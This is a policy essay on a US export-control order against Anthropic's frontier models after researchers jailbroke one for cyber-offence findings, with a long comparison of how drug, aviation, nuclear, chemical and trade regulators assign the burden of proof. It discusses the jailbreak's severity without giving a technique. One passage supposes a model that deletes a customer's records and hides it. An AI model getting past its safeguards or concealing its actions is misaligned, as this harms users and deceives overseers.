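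Anthropic did publish test results. It gave weaker models the task in Amazon's report, and says that many of them, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same software flaws as Fable 5. Every model it tested, even the much less capable Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the report's one demonstration that a flaw could be exploited. If these results are right, what the researchers obtained from Fable 5 added almost no risk beyond what weaker models already posed.

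More than 100 security specialists made the same argument in an open letter to Lutnick. They described Mythos-class models as "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, according to SC Media. They also said the order had taken the best models away from defenders "without any real risk to justify it", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*.

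All of these critics had an interest in the outcome. Anthropic was testing its own product with a lot of money at stake, and many of the signatories wanted their tools back. "Not uniquely good" is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own description of Mythos 5 as better than every other model. Katie Moussouris, who runs the company Luta Security, is a more useful witness because she read Amazon's report, which Anthropic shared with her. She told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line with what's actually in the research report".

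The government has a decent reply, although officials never set it out in full. Getting past the safeguards at all may matter more than what the researchers obtained. If outsiders found a gap within days, a determined attacker might find a wider one and gain access to a model that outperforms nearly all human hackers. Administration officials went further in FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, saying that the workaround had opened the model's full cyber abilities. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos, and that nobody has found a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of forbidden tasks.

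Someone with the report and access to the model could have settled much of this factual dispute, and CAISI was well placed to do so. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers have now tested both the old and the new safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic is reporting their view accurately, the government's own testers thought highly of the safeguards that had prompted the order. But even the strongest safeguards in the industry can be too weak for its most dangerous model.

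The two sides also had no common scale for how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since proposed one, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would rate a jailbreak by how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others could discover it. On Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would score very low on the first measure and low on the second, but officials who believed it had unlocked the model's full abilities would have scored it high on both.

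### Did officials try anything milder?

The administration defends the order by saying it tried persuasion first. A senior White House official told Politico that the administration had begged Anthropic for hours to cooperate and turned to export controls only as "a last resort". David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, wrote on X that Amodei had said the jailbreak posed no serious risk and had refused to fix it. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would never have issued the order if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

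People close to Anthropic say instead that the first call contained no details, only a demand to remove the model within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything. Officials claimed they could not reach Amodei because he was at a wellness retreat. A source close to Anthropic told FOX Business that there was no retreat and that the company's executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

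The two accounts differ in tone, but in both, Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was minor and left the model running when officials asked the company to take it down. The administration took this as a refusal, while Anthropic may have thought it was asking for evidence before withdrawing a product it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

Even by their own account, the officials showed only that a voluntary shutdown had failed. They did not explain why a narrower order would have failed too. They could have given Anthropic a few days to block the reported technique, left Mythos 5 with the partners who already had it, or required the company to send risky requests to a weaker model. The last option is roughly how the problem ended. When the new classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, Opus 4.8 handles it instead. The classifier flags harmless coding requests more often, but this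 is a much smaller loss to users than losing the model.

The order had no end date, scheduled review or stated condition for lifting it. A pause of a few days while CAISI tested the model would have been fairly easy to defend, since nobody could be sure that Friday afternoon that a fix would work.

Four members of Congress from both parties asked about most of these points in a June 18 letter (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They wanted the factual basis for the order, the technical evaluations behind it and the criteria for lifting it. They also asked whether models that were not restricted had the same capability, and whether officials had given Anthropic their evidence and a chance to fix the problem. Another question was about consultation within the government. Kessler testified in July that BIS had not put the order through an interagency review and did not have to.

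### How export controls reach a model that never leaves its servers

Export law covers goods, software and technology. Sending a controlled item abroad is an export, and so is revealing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States, which is called a "deemed export". The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) usually publishes lists of what needs a licence, but it can also privately tell a single company that a particular transaction now needs one. It does this in an "is informed" letter. BIS sent such letters to the chipmaker Nvidia in 2025 about products bound for China, according to Mondaq.

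Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the order depends on two new claims: that the model itself is an item under export law, and that giving someone remote access to it counts as an export or transfer. Exported chips physically cross a border, but a user of Fable 5 sends a request and receives an answer while the weights stay on the servers.

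Both claims can be challenged. The statute defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use an item, and Lutnick did not say which item Fable 5 was necessary for. The claim about remote access contradicts BIS's own opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on its website. They advised companies that using software in the cloud is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was also considering a Remote Access Security Act to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS did not already have it, though legislators sometimes write a law to confirm a power that an agency already claims.

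Mayer Brown, a law firm, also offers a narrower reading, that BIS was concerned about the offensive cyber material the models can produce. That concern would be easier to defend as a basis for the order if the order had covered only such output, but it covered every use of both models.

One of the two provisions Lutnick cited is section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. In the same section, Congress set up a process for identifying such technologies that involves several departments, public comment and a review of what foreign countries are developing. The four members of Congress asked whether the department had followed the required process and, if not, what entitled it to skip it.

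The other provision, section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, lets BIS require a licence when there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will go to a military-intelligence user or use in certain countries. The rule sets no minimum probability or amount of damage. BIS does not have to publish its evidence, give the company a hearing first or consider whether a filter would be enough. It can come close to meeting the rule by repeating the rule's wording, whereas an EU authority that withdrew a model would have to state the "exact grounds" for its decision.

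It is limited by who might receive the item. In an August 2026 letter published by the Office of Sen. Wyden, senators call military-intelligence users a "narrow subset" of foreign military, intelligence and security bodies, one that excludes civilian agencies such as China's Ministry of State Security. Criminal gangs also fall outside it. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities give some factual support to concern about foreign military intelligence, but finds no precedent for using that concern to require a licence for every foreign person in every country.

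Anthropic could have applied for licences through the department's usual online portal. That process works for a shipment of machine tools, but it is not a realistic way to serve the foreign share of hundreds of millions of users.

### Why a court could do so little

A company that objects to a federal agency's decision normally sues under the Administrative Procedure Act. A judge can set the decision aside if it is arbitrary or the agency's evidence doesn't support it, so the agency has to produce reasons and a record. But section 4821 of title 50 of the US Code exempts actions taken under the 2018 export control law from the Administrative Procedure Act's requirements for public notice and comment and from its provisions on judicial review. BIS can therefore act on weak evidence with little risk that a judge will examine it.

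A company can still bring constitutional claims, or argue that officials exceeded the powers Congress gave them. The second argument is hard to win. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a clothing manufacturer challenged its place on a BIS blacklist and lost, because the federal appeals court in Washington required it to show that the agency had plainly violated a clear and mandatory limit in the statute. A challenge to the Fable 5 order might have had a better chance, because whether remote access counts as an export is a question about the limits of the law. But a court could find that question debatable, in which case the order would not be a plain violation. Either way, the judge would not have had to decide whether Fable 5 was dangerous.

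One customer, Legion LegalTech, a Californian company with software developers in Canada, did sue. On June 23 it asked a court in Washington to set the order aside and called the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access*. TechRadar's *Way out of line* reports that Legion argued no existing export classification covers access to a model in the cloud. On July 7, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reported that Legion had dropped its claims after the government rescinded the order. The court therefore never ruled on them.

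Anthropic did not join the case. It was already fighting the administration in court over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk, and it needed the Commerce Department's goodwill to get Fable 5 back. For a company in that position, negotiating for 18 days is probably better than litigating for a year, so a court may not test the legal theory behind the order for some time.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the request without an order

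On June 26, the day Lutnick partly released Mythos 5, OpenAI began the restricted release of GPT-5.6 Sol that officials had requested. It had previewed the model's capabilities to the government. In its announcement, quoted by Mayer Brown, OpenAI called the arrangement a "short-term step" and the best route to broader availability "in the coming weeks". According to Axios, OpenAI also said such reviews were not sustainable.

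The request to OpenAI did less damage than the order to Anthropic, because no existing customer lost a service and OpenAI could plan the launch around it. But the request also gave people less to check. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic at least cited two provisions, which lawyers could compare with the facts and Legion could challenge.

When a developer is free to refuse a request, officials have to persuade it, so the quality of their evidence matters. The evidence matters much less if the developer expects an order to follow a refusal. In July, Kessler came close to confirming that developers do expect this. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next developer come forward voluntarily, Kessler answered that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model whose developer bypasses the June executive order, and that companies now know this. An administration official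 had already told Axios in June that any model at the level of Mythos or above would need to go through the administration.

OpenAI may have found the officials' concerns convincing, or it may have wanted good relations with them. In the statement Mayer Brown quotes, OpenAI gave a rough timescale but did not say what officials had found. Outsiders could better judge OpenAI's reasons if the government put such requests in writing and stated the risk, the access it would accept in the meantime, and a date or test result that would end the delay.

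## Who must prove the point: the developer or the regulator?

The US government and Anthropic never agreed on how dangerous the Fable 5 jailbreak was, and the model stayed offline while they argued. In effect, the developer lost because the question was unresolved. Legislators normally decide in advance which side loses when the evidence is unclear, and they have decided differently for different products.

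### Drugs, aircraft and reactors

A company may not sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. Federal law (section 355 of title 21 of the U.S. Code) lists seven grounds on which the agency must refuse. One is that tests show the drug is unsafe "or do not show that such drug is safe", which puts the burden of proof on the company. The FDA must also refuse if the company has not run adequate tests "by all methods reasonably applicable", or if the agency has too little information to judge. The agency does not have to prove harm, but it can refuse only after offering the company a hearing and finding that one of the grounds applies. If none applies, it must approve the drug.

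A drug company has to show that its drug is safe under the conditions "prescribed, recommended, or suggested in the proposed labeling", not that it is safe for everyone. A chemotherapy drug can be poisonous and still pass, because the label limits it to certain patients and doses.

Once a drug is on the market, the FDA needs new evidence to withdraw approval. It can act if later experience or tests show that the drug is unsafe, or if new evidence, read together with the old, shows that the drug "is not shown to be safe". Amazon's report on Fable 5 would have counted as new evidence under such a rule, although Anthropic could have replied that it had acknowledged at launch that a jailbreak was possible.

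Aircraft makers carry the same burden but must meet more detailed requirements. The aviation rules in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, require an applicant for a type certificate (the approval of a design) to show compliance with every applicable requirement and explain how it complied. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must then find that "no feature or characteristic makes it unsafe" for its category. If both conditions are met, the applicant is "entitled" to the certificate, so the FAA can't refuse out of general unease. Section 44704 of title 49 of the U.S. Code lets the FAA make the applicant run any test the agency considers necessary for safety. If a design is too novel for the existing standards, the FAA writes special conditions for it, which must achieve an equivalent level of safety.

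For nuclear plants, the usual phrase is "reasonable assurance of adequate protection". "Adequate protection" comes from the Atomic Energy Act, and "reasonable assurance" comes from the rules of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Neither phrase has a numerical threshold. According to the eCFR's *Issuance of combined licenses*, the NRC may license a plant if it finds reasonable assurance that the company will build and run it in line with the licence, the Act and the regulations. It must also find that the licence will not be "inimical" to public health and safety. Newer rules for advanced reactors, reproduced by CustomsMobile, require the same findings.

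In *Power Reactor Co. v. Electricians* (1961), the U.S. Supreme Court read the Atomic Energy Act as requiring a "positive finding" of adequate protection before a reactor operates, so a lack of evidence of danger would not be enough. The Court did allow the company to start building before that finding. Regulators later licensed the reactor, Fermi 1 near Detroit, and part of its fuel melted in 1966. A positive finding can be wrong because it is a judgement on the evidence available at the time.

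In the invented case of the 40 volunteers, a regulator with the FDA's powers could refuse the release because the trial does not show that the model is safe.

### Oklo: a refusal without a finding of danger

In January 2022, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) refused to license a reactor although it had found nothing wrong with it. Oklo, a Californian start-up, had applied in March 2020 to build the reactor, called the Aurora, at the Idaho National Laboratory. The Aurora was tiny for a power reactor, at 1.5 megawatts, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Dismisses Application for Oklo Advanced Nuclear Reactor* (2022).

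According to the NRC's refusal letter, *Oklo Inc* (2022), staff saw gaps in the application at once. They could have declined to open a full review, but they agreed to an unusual two-step process and expected Oklo to fill the gaps within about five months.

Staff still wanted to know how Oklo had identified the worst credible accident and how it had decided which parts of the reactor were essential to safety. Oklo maintained that it needed no equipment classed as safety-related to control the reaction, remove heat or contain radioactive material. That may be true of such a small reactor, but Oklo did not explain in enough detail how it had reached that conclusion. The scope of the rest of the review depended on the answer.

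Staff held public meetings, examined Oklo's internal documents and sent written questions. In December 2020, Oklo asked them to pause. In July 2021, it submitted two general reports on its methods, which staff said contained "conceptual information, rather than repeatable methodologies". Staff identified eight areas where the reports needed more information, and found nothing substantially new in the revisions Oklo submitted that October.

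The NRC based its refusal on a rule that lets it deny an application if the applicant does not answer a request for information in time. The agency wrote in its letter that staff "made no findings regarding the safety of the design". Oklo could apply again or demand a hearing.

The NRC still had to justify itself by showing what it had asked, why the answers mattered and how long the company had been given to provide them, but it didn't have to show danger. An AI regulator could make a similar case against a developer that claimed its model couldn't help anyone build a weapon but wouldn't explain how it had tested this. In its letter, the NRC tells the company exactly what is missing, which the Commerce Department did not do in its letter to Anthropic.

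A regulator could abuse this kind of refusal, because it can always ask another question. The record suggests that this didn't happen in Oklo's case, since staff reduced four topics to two by closing one and merging another into the remaining two.

### Consumer products: the regulator must make the case

Companies can sell most household goods in the United States without permission. If the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) wants to ban a type of product by rule, it has to make the findings in section 2058 of title 15 of the U.S. Code and include them in the rule:

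- the rule is "reasonably necessary to eliminate or reduce an unreasonable risk of injury";
- the rule is in the public interest;
- no feasible safety standard would adequately protect the public;
- the expected benefits bear a reasonable relationship to the costs;
- the rule imposes the "least burdensome requirement" that prevents or adequately reduces the risk.

If manufacturers have adopted a voluntary standard for the same risk, the Consumer Product Safety Commission must also find that the standard is unlikely to reduce the risk enough or that too few companies will follow it. If the evidence falls short on any of these points, the product stays on sale.

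A regulator with these duties would probably lose if it relied on the evidence from the 40 volunteers. Even if it could establish an unreasonable risk, it would have to explain why a standard for filters or user vetting would not be enough. It might also struggle to make the finding on voluntary standards, because the large AI developers already publish safety frameworks. The regulator would have to show that those frameworks were too weak or that companies ignored them.

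The comparison is not exact. These findings apply to rules that cover a whole type of product, and recalls of one company's product follow a different section of the law. Congress can also bypass the findings, as it did in 2022 when it banned inclined sleepers for infants and padded crib bumpers by statute.

### New chemicals: limits while the evidence comes in

Until 2016, US law treated new chemicals much like consumer goods. A manufacturer had to give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) 90 days' notice but did not have to test the chemical first, and most companies didn't. If the EPA did nothing, the company could start production. The agency could demand tests only if it had enough evidence to show that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk, or that the company would make it in large quantities with significant exposure. The Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group,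 called this a "Catch-22" because the EPA needed data before it could ask for data. Officials often had to estimate a new chemical's toxicity from data on chemicals with similar molecules.

Congress rewrote the law in 2016. Under section 2604 of title 15 of the U.S. Code, the EPA must now reach a conclusion on every new chemical before a company may start making it. If the EPA finds an unreasonable risk, it must restrict or prohibit the chemical. If it finds that such a risk is "not likely", the company can start at once.

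The EPA can also conclude that it has too little information for "a reasoned evaluation". Before 2016, it could act on that ground only if there was also a sign of possible risk or large exposure. Now missing information is enough, and the agency must issue an order that prohibits or limits the chemical "to the extent necessary" to protect against an unreasonable risk. The company may then produce the chemical only within those limits, including while it gathers the missing data.

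This arrangement doesn't require the manufacturer to prove safety or the EPA to prove danger. If the risk is uncertain, the EPA imposes restrictions that it can fit to the problem. OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners looked similar from the outside, but there was no written order or published finding. The approach depends on restrictions that can be enforced, so it would not work for a model whose weights have been published.

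### When the regulator misses its deadline

A law can put the burden of proof on one side and then shift it to the other by setting a deadline. If a product goes on sale whenever the regulator fails to answer in time, the regulator has to build a case against it before the deadline.

| Decision | Time allowed | If the regulator misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Sale of a new drug | 180 days, or longer by agreement | The drug stays off the market |
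| Clinical trial of a new drug | 30 days | The trial may begin |
| New chemical, before 2016 | 90 days, extendable to 180 | The company may start production |
| New chemical, since 2016 | 90 days, extendable to 180 | The company must wait but gets its fee back |
| Aircraft design | Milestones agreed with the applicant | Senior managers take over the issue, and the design stays uncertified |
| Nuclear plant | 36 months, on the NRC's general schedule | The plant stays unlicensed |
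| Consumer product rule | 60 days after the proposal, extendable | The product stays on sale |

Until 1962, drug applications took effect automatically after 60 days unless the FDA objected. When Merrell applied in 1960 to sell thalidomide, the FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had no proof that it was harmful. She repeatedly judged the application incomplete, and each new submission restarted the 60 days. Merrell was still waiting in late 1961 when doctors in Germany linked the drug to severe birth defects. Congress ended automatic approval the following year. Kelsey's doubts were well founded, but a regulator who was merely short of staff could have used the same method.

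Blocking products by default has the opposite weakness, because a regulator can refuse a product by doing nothing and never give reasons. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2023 that the EPA usually completed less than 10% of its new chemical reviews within 90 days. The refunded fee is small compensation. A company can sue over the delay, but a court will normally order the agency only to decide, not to approve the product. If budget cuts leave an agency with too few reviewers, almost every product gets through when the default is to allow release, and almost none when the default is to block it.

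Drug law uses both defaults, depending on how many people are exposed. A trial involves a limited number of patients under medical supervision, so it may begin after 30 days unless the FDA orders a "clinical hold". If it does, the FDA must specify its basis, including the information it relied on, and respond within 30 days to any written request to lift the hold. Sale to the public requires approval, however long that takes. Legislators could copy this for AI by letting developers release a model to vetted partners unless the regulator objects by a deadline, but requiring approval before they publish the weights. The deadlines would probably need to be shorter than those for drugs, since newer models may surpass a frontier model during a 180-day wait.

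### The case for making AI developers prove safety

*Affirmative Safety* (2024), by Akash Wasil and colleagues, proposes that developers of high-risk AI should have to show that they keep certain risks below thresholds set by a regulator. Developers would draw their evidence from the model's outputs, internal workings and training, and from the company's security and emergency plans. A related proposal is the safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety Cases* (2024), by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, describes several forms this argument could take. A developer might argue that its model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it from causing one, or that it would behave safely even if it could do harm.

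Some other industries are already legally required to produce safety cases. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain barred companies from operating offshore platforms until the safety regulator had accepted their safety cases.

AI developers and regulators have adopted parts of the safety case approach, but not the legal burden of proving safety before release. Google DeepMind's safety framework provides for safety case reviews before it launches models that reach certain danger thresholds, and Britain's AI Security Institute has published safety case templates. The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models, a voluntary way of complying with the AI Act, goes further by requiring companies that sign it to give the AI Office a report justifying why they consider a model's systemic risks acceptable. But companies can release the model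 before the AI Office accepts the report. Neither the AI Act nor the state laws in California, New York and Illinois make an accepted safety case a condition of release.

Supporters of placing the legal burden on developers point out that developers know far more about their models than any regulator. This gap can remain even when a regulator must approve a product before its release. The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX without fully understanding a flight-control system that Boeing had made more powerful during development. Two crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Congress then required makers of large airliners to disclose any system that operates a safety-critical function without a pilot's command, with penalties of up to $1 million for knowing violations.

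Opponents can answer that disclosure is enough. Lawyers distinguish the burden of production, the duty to bring evidence, from the burden of persuasion, which decides who loses if the evidence is inconclusive. A law could require developers to test their models and hand over the results but still require the government to prove danger.

This is a good answer where a regulator knows which tests to order. Where it doesn't, incentives matter more. Under the old chemicals law, manufacturers had little to disclose because ignorance did them no harm. A company that loses when the evidence is unclear will pay for better evidence and look for the tests that would settle the question.

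Supporters also argue that some harm is irreversible. This is hard to dispute for downloadable weights but less convincing for a hosted model, since Anthropic switched off Fable 5 in an evening. But switching off a model does not eliminate a virus that someone has already made with its help, so the argument is still somewhat convincing for the most serious risks.

### The case against

Critics object that nobody can prove a general-purpose model safe. Regulators approve drugs and aircraft for specific uses, but people use chatbots for things their developers never considered, and some try to defeat the safeguards.

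Supporters reply that no existing approval law demands absolute safety. A regulator could list a few catastrophic threat pathways and ask for reasonable assurance on those alone, much as the FAA writes special conditions for a novel design. That would narrow the problem, but the FAA can compare a new design with detailed standards and decades of accident records, while AI regulators have no agreed measure of how much evidence is enough. "Reasonable assurance" could therefore come to mean whatever satisfies the official in charge. Even after decades of licensing reactors, the NRC spent 22 months failing to agree with Oklo on how to identify a worst-case accident.

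A developer might also meet the burden of proof with a persuasive document even though its model is unsafe. Britain's Royal Air Force had a safety case for its Nimrod patrol aircraft, but one of the aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people preparing it assumed the aircraft was safe. Supporters of putting the burden on developers would say that an independent regulator should have read the safety case critically, but that requires officials who understand the technology well enough to reject a persuasive document.

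A second objection is that refusals do harm that is hard to see. Patients rarely find out that a delayed drug would have helped them, whereas deaths caused by an approved drug become widely known. Officials therefore have more reason to fear a bad approval than a slow one. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the 1962 drug law had cut the number of new drugs by more than half without making them better, though other researchers dispute how much of the fall the law caused.

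Supporters can reply that the law could require the regulator to weigh benefits. Existing statutes differ on this. The FDA must use a structured assessment of benefits and risks, and the CPSC must compare benefits with costs, but the EPA must judge a new chemical's risk "without consideration of costs". Weighing benefits would help, particularly because developers have a strong reason to document them, but it would not remove an official's fear of blame.

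Critics also warn that the burden would favour established companies, which can afford the testing and lawyers and withstand the delay. Supporters usually answer that the rules would cover only frontier models, and that a company that can spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training can afford to test the result. Legislators could also reduce the cost for later entrants. Chemicals law excuses a company from submitting certain data if the EPA already holds it for an equivalent substance, and makers of generic drugs can rely on the original company's trials. Similar provisions would help less with AI, because two models are never equivalent in the way two batches of a molecule are. A newcomer could reuse published test methods but would still have to run the tests.

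Companies that publish weights would find it harder to make a safety case, because they could not rely on filters or account bans. Critics conclude that putting the burden of proof on developers would push out open-weight models and leave the market to a few large firms. Supporters think the extra risk of publishing weights justifies the heavier burden.

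## Must the regulator name a specific harm?

Someone has to describe the danger, whichever side carries the burden of proof. A regulator could name a broad category, such as "cybersecurity risk", or describe an attack step by step. A more detailed description gives the developer more to respond to, but the regulator is also more likely to get something wrong.

### Four levels of detail

Suppose a developer has given a few partners a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software, and now wants to offer it to the public. Government testers try it on 20 programs of the kind that control pumps and valves in water plants. It breaks into seven of them without human help, and the regulator decides to delay the public release. The regulator could explain its decision in any of these ways:

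| What the regulator names | Sentence of reasons | What the developer can answer |
|---|---|---|
| A risk category | "Releasing the model would create an unacceptable cybersecurity risk." | Very little. It can list its safeguards and hope that one of them deals with whatever worries the regulator. |
| A capability | "The model broke into 7 of 20 industrial control programs without human help." | It can repeat the test, dispute the scoring, or show that a model already on sale breaks into six. |
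| A threat pathway | "A gang without specialist skills could use the model to break into small water plants, which are slow to fix flaws, and cut off a town's water for days." | It can dispute any step. Perhaps the plants are not connected to the internet, the filter blocks such requests, or free tools would work as well. |
| An actor or incident | "On May 4, a ransomware gang used a partner's account to shut down a water plant with the model's help." | It can check its logs, show that it has closed the account, or show that the gang used a different model. |

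Naming the capability is much better than naming the category, because anyone with the model and the 20 programs can check the result. But the developer might accept the result and still ask who would attack a water plant, and how. The EU's scientific panel has to point to a "concrete identifiable risk" before it alerts the AI Office. That standard probably requires more than naming a category, but not necessarily describing a full pathway to harm.

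A detailed account isn't always well supported. The testers measured the seven break-ins, but an official may have imagined the gang without specialist skills. Each added step also makes events less likely to unfold exactly as described. If an attack has five steps and each has an even chance of working, the whole attack succeeds about 3% of the time. If there are 20 independent attacks of that kind, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 47%. A rule that made the regulator choose one pathway and prove it would therefore understate the danger of a model that people can misuse in many ways.

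The reason a regulator gives also limits which restrictions it can justify. A gang's use of one partner's account is a good reason to close the account and perhaps to pause partner access, but a poor reason to keep the model from the public for a year. Naming an actor achieves little if the regulator leaves out the rest of the pathway to harm, as Lutnick's letter about Fable 5 did.

### Antibiotics in animal feed

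European judges have allowed governments to act on an unproven harm. In December 1998, the Council of the European Union, made up of national ministers, banned four antibiotics as additives in animal feed. Farmers had used them for years in low doses to make animals grow faster. Some scientists feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and that the resistance would pass to people, mainly through food, leaving doctors without drugs they needed. Nobody had established that link when the Council acted, but the court upheld the ban, according to its press release, reproduced in Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002).

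Pfizer, the world's only producer of virginiamycin, one of the four antibiotics, sued. It could cite the EU's own scientific committee on animal nutrition, which had studied Danish data and concluded in July 1998 that virginiamycin was not an immediate risk to public health in Denmark. Danish officials then submitted a study of live rats with new evidence that resistance could pass from animals to humans. According to Segnana (2002) in *The Precautionary Principle*, the committee replied only that the study contained nothing new.

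The Court of First Instance upheld the ban in *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002). It held that authorities may act before a risk's "reality and seriousness" become fully apparent, but not on a "purely hypothetical" risk founded on "mere conjecture". The scientific data available at the time must adequately support the existence of the risk, and the authorities may not insist on zero risk. They may also depart from their experts' advice, but Segnana notes that they must then explain why, with reasoning of at least the same scientific standard as the advice.

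The Council had been fairly specific about the harm. It could name the substance, the mechanism, the likely route and the eventual damage, but it could not show that enough resistance would pass to people to matter. Pfizer argued that Danish doctors were treating the relevant infections successfully, that new drugs would become available, and that resistant bacteria infected only patients with weak immune systems. The court answered that resistance is virtually irreversible and that the Council could act to preserve drugs that doctors might need later.

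The EU's AI Act also aims to protect health and safety, so a court might well apply a similar test to a decision to withdraw a model. The invented trial with 40 volunteers would probably be enough to show that a risk is not "purely hypothetical", despite its wide confidence interval, because it produced data about the model itself. An official's essay on what such a model might do would not be enough. American law has no general equivalent of the precautionary principle the Council relied on.

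### Hormones and apples

Trade judges have been stricter about how closely the evidence must match the product. Under World Trade Organization (WTO) rules, a government that restricts imports to protect human, animal or plant health must base the restriction on a risk assessment. In *EC–Hormones*, the United States and Canada challenged a European ban on meat from cattle treated with growth hormones. The European Communities (EC), the EU's forerunner, submitted studies that linked the hormones to cancer.

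The WTO's Appellate Body ruled against the EC in January 1998. It accepted that the studies showed a general risk of cancer, but found that they were not "sufficiently specific to the case at hand" because they hadn't examined the residues left in meat when farmers use the hormones to promote growth. One scientist estimated that such meat would cause one case of breast cancer per million women. The Appellate Body discounted his estimate because he had not studied the residues himself, not because the risk was small. The agreement sets no minimum size of risk, and a government may sometimes rely on a minority of qualified scientists.

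The EC also warned that some farmers would misuse the hormones, much as some users try to get around a chatbot's safeguards. The Appellate Body agreed that a risk assessment can cover misuse, since the assessment should deal with the world "where people live and work and die" and not just the laboratory. But the EC had not assessed how much misuse there would be or what effects it would have.

*Japan–Apples* concerned fire blight, a bacterial disease of apple and pear trees. Japan required inspections of American orchards, and a 500-metre buffer zone around them, before it would import their apples. Its assessment considered all the plants that might carry the disease as a group, including nursery stock, a known source of its spread, and did not estimate how likely apples were to bring the disease in. The WTO's Appellate Body held that this did not count as a risk assessment. A government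 may organise its analysis as it likes, but it must estimate how likely the disease is to arrive by each route. The judges gave the example that a "risk of cancer" has no meaning unless a source is specified, such as "from smoking cigarettes".

Japan also argued that infected apples might arrive through mistakes or illegal shipments. The Appellate Body replied that Japan had to prove its own claims, and that there was no evidence that American growers had ever sent such apples. In November 2003, it upheld the ruling that Japan's restrictions lacked sufficient scientific evidence, as the Los Angeles Times' *Japan Taken to Task on Apple Restrictions* reported.

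These health and plant rules don't cover AI models, and trade judges have a particular reason to be suspicious, because governments sometimes use health rules to protect their own farmers from foreign competition. But a government may also want to protect its own AI companies. A regulator that blocked a model by citing general research on chatbots and biological weapons would have roughly the same problem the EC had with its cancer studies. It would have shown a general danger, but not that releasing this particular model, with its safeguards, adds to it.

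### Grounding an aircraft before anyone knows the cause

In November 2025, the FAA grounded every MD-11, a large three-engine jet, after one lost its left engine and pylon (the structure that attaches the engine to the wing) during take-off. Under eCFR's *Part 39—Airworthiness Directives* (2002), the FAA issues such an order when it finds that an "unsafe condition" exists in a product and is likely to exist or develop in others of the same design. FAA's *Emergency Airworthiness Directive (AD) 2025-23-51* (2025) identified what had broken and the possible result, "loss of continued safe flight and landing", but said that the cause was still under investigation.

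The owners could fly each aircraft again once it had been inspected and repaired as needed, using a method the FAA had approved. Under the general rules, anyone may also propose a different fix if it provides an acceptable level of safety.

In the antibiotics case, the Council had a plausible mechanism for harm but no proof that anyone was being harmed, while the FAA had a wreck but didn't know the mechanism. Each could still point to something that scientists or investigators had observed about the product. An AI regulator could do the same after an incident. If a model deleted a customer's records and then hid what it had done, the regulator could call that an unsafe condition before anyone understood the cause. The second finding, that other copies are likely to share the condition, would be easier to make than in aviation, because every copy of a model has the same weights, whereas two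 aircraft of the same design wear differently. The developer could still reply that the customer had set the model up in an unusual way.

### Lists and thresholds as stand-ins

Legislators can narrow the possible harms in advance by listing categories of risk. The EU's examples of systemic risk, California's definition of catastrophic risk and the four risk categories in Anthropic's proposal all limit the risks a regulator can cite. Such a list prevents a regulator from blocking a model for making offensive jokes. But "cyber offence" is only a category. A regulator that cites it hasn't told the developer which specific harm it expects, even if the category comes from a statute.

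A capability threshold leaves the regulator less to prove, because the people who write it have already considered how a model could lead to harm. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, for instance, set its "High" threshold for biology at a model that could meaningfully help people with basic technical training create known biological or chemical threats. That definition covers who would act, what help they would get and what they could make. If a law used it, the regulator would have to show only that a model had crossed the threshold. Similarly, police enforcing a speed limit don't have to show that a particular driver would have hit anyone.

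A model may also cross a threshold and be harmless in practice, because its safeguards work or because free models crossed the threshold months ago and the release would add no new danger. A dangerous model may stay below every threshold because nobody anticipated the danger it poses. The first problem is easier to fix, because the law can let the developer argue that crossing the threshold doesn't matter in its case. To deal with the second, the law would need to let the regulator act on a danger that isn't listed, and could reasonably require a more detailed justification when it does.

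Regulators may also want to infer that one model is dangerous because a similar one is. The court that decided *Pfizer* allowed this kind of inference in a companion case on another antibiotic, bacitracin zinc. The Council had banned it based on what was known about other antibiotics, without asking the scientific committee about it specifically. The WTO rejected a similar inference in *EC–Hormones*. The EC argued that one hormone, melengestrol acetate, mimics progesterone, but it had no study of how closely related the two were or what the residues would do to people. The FAA (2025) soon extended its MD-11 grounding order to older jets because their engine-pylon structure was similar.

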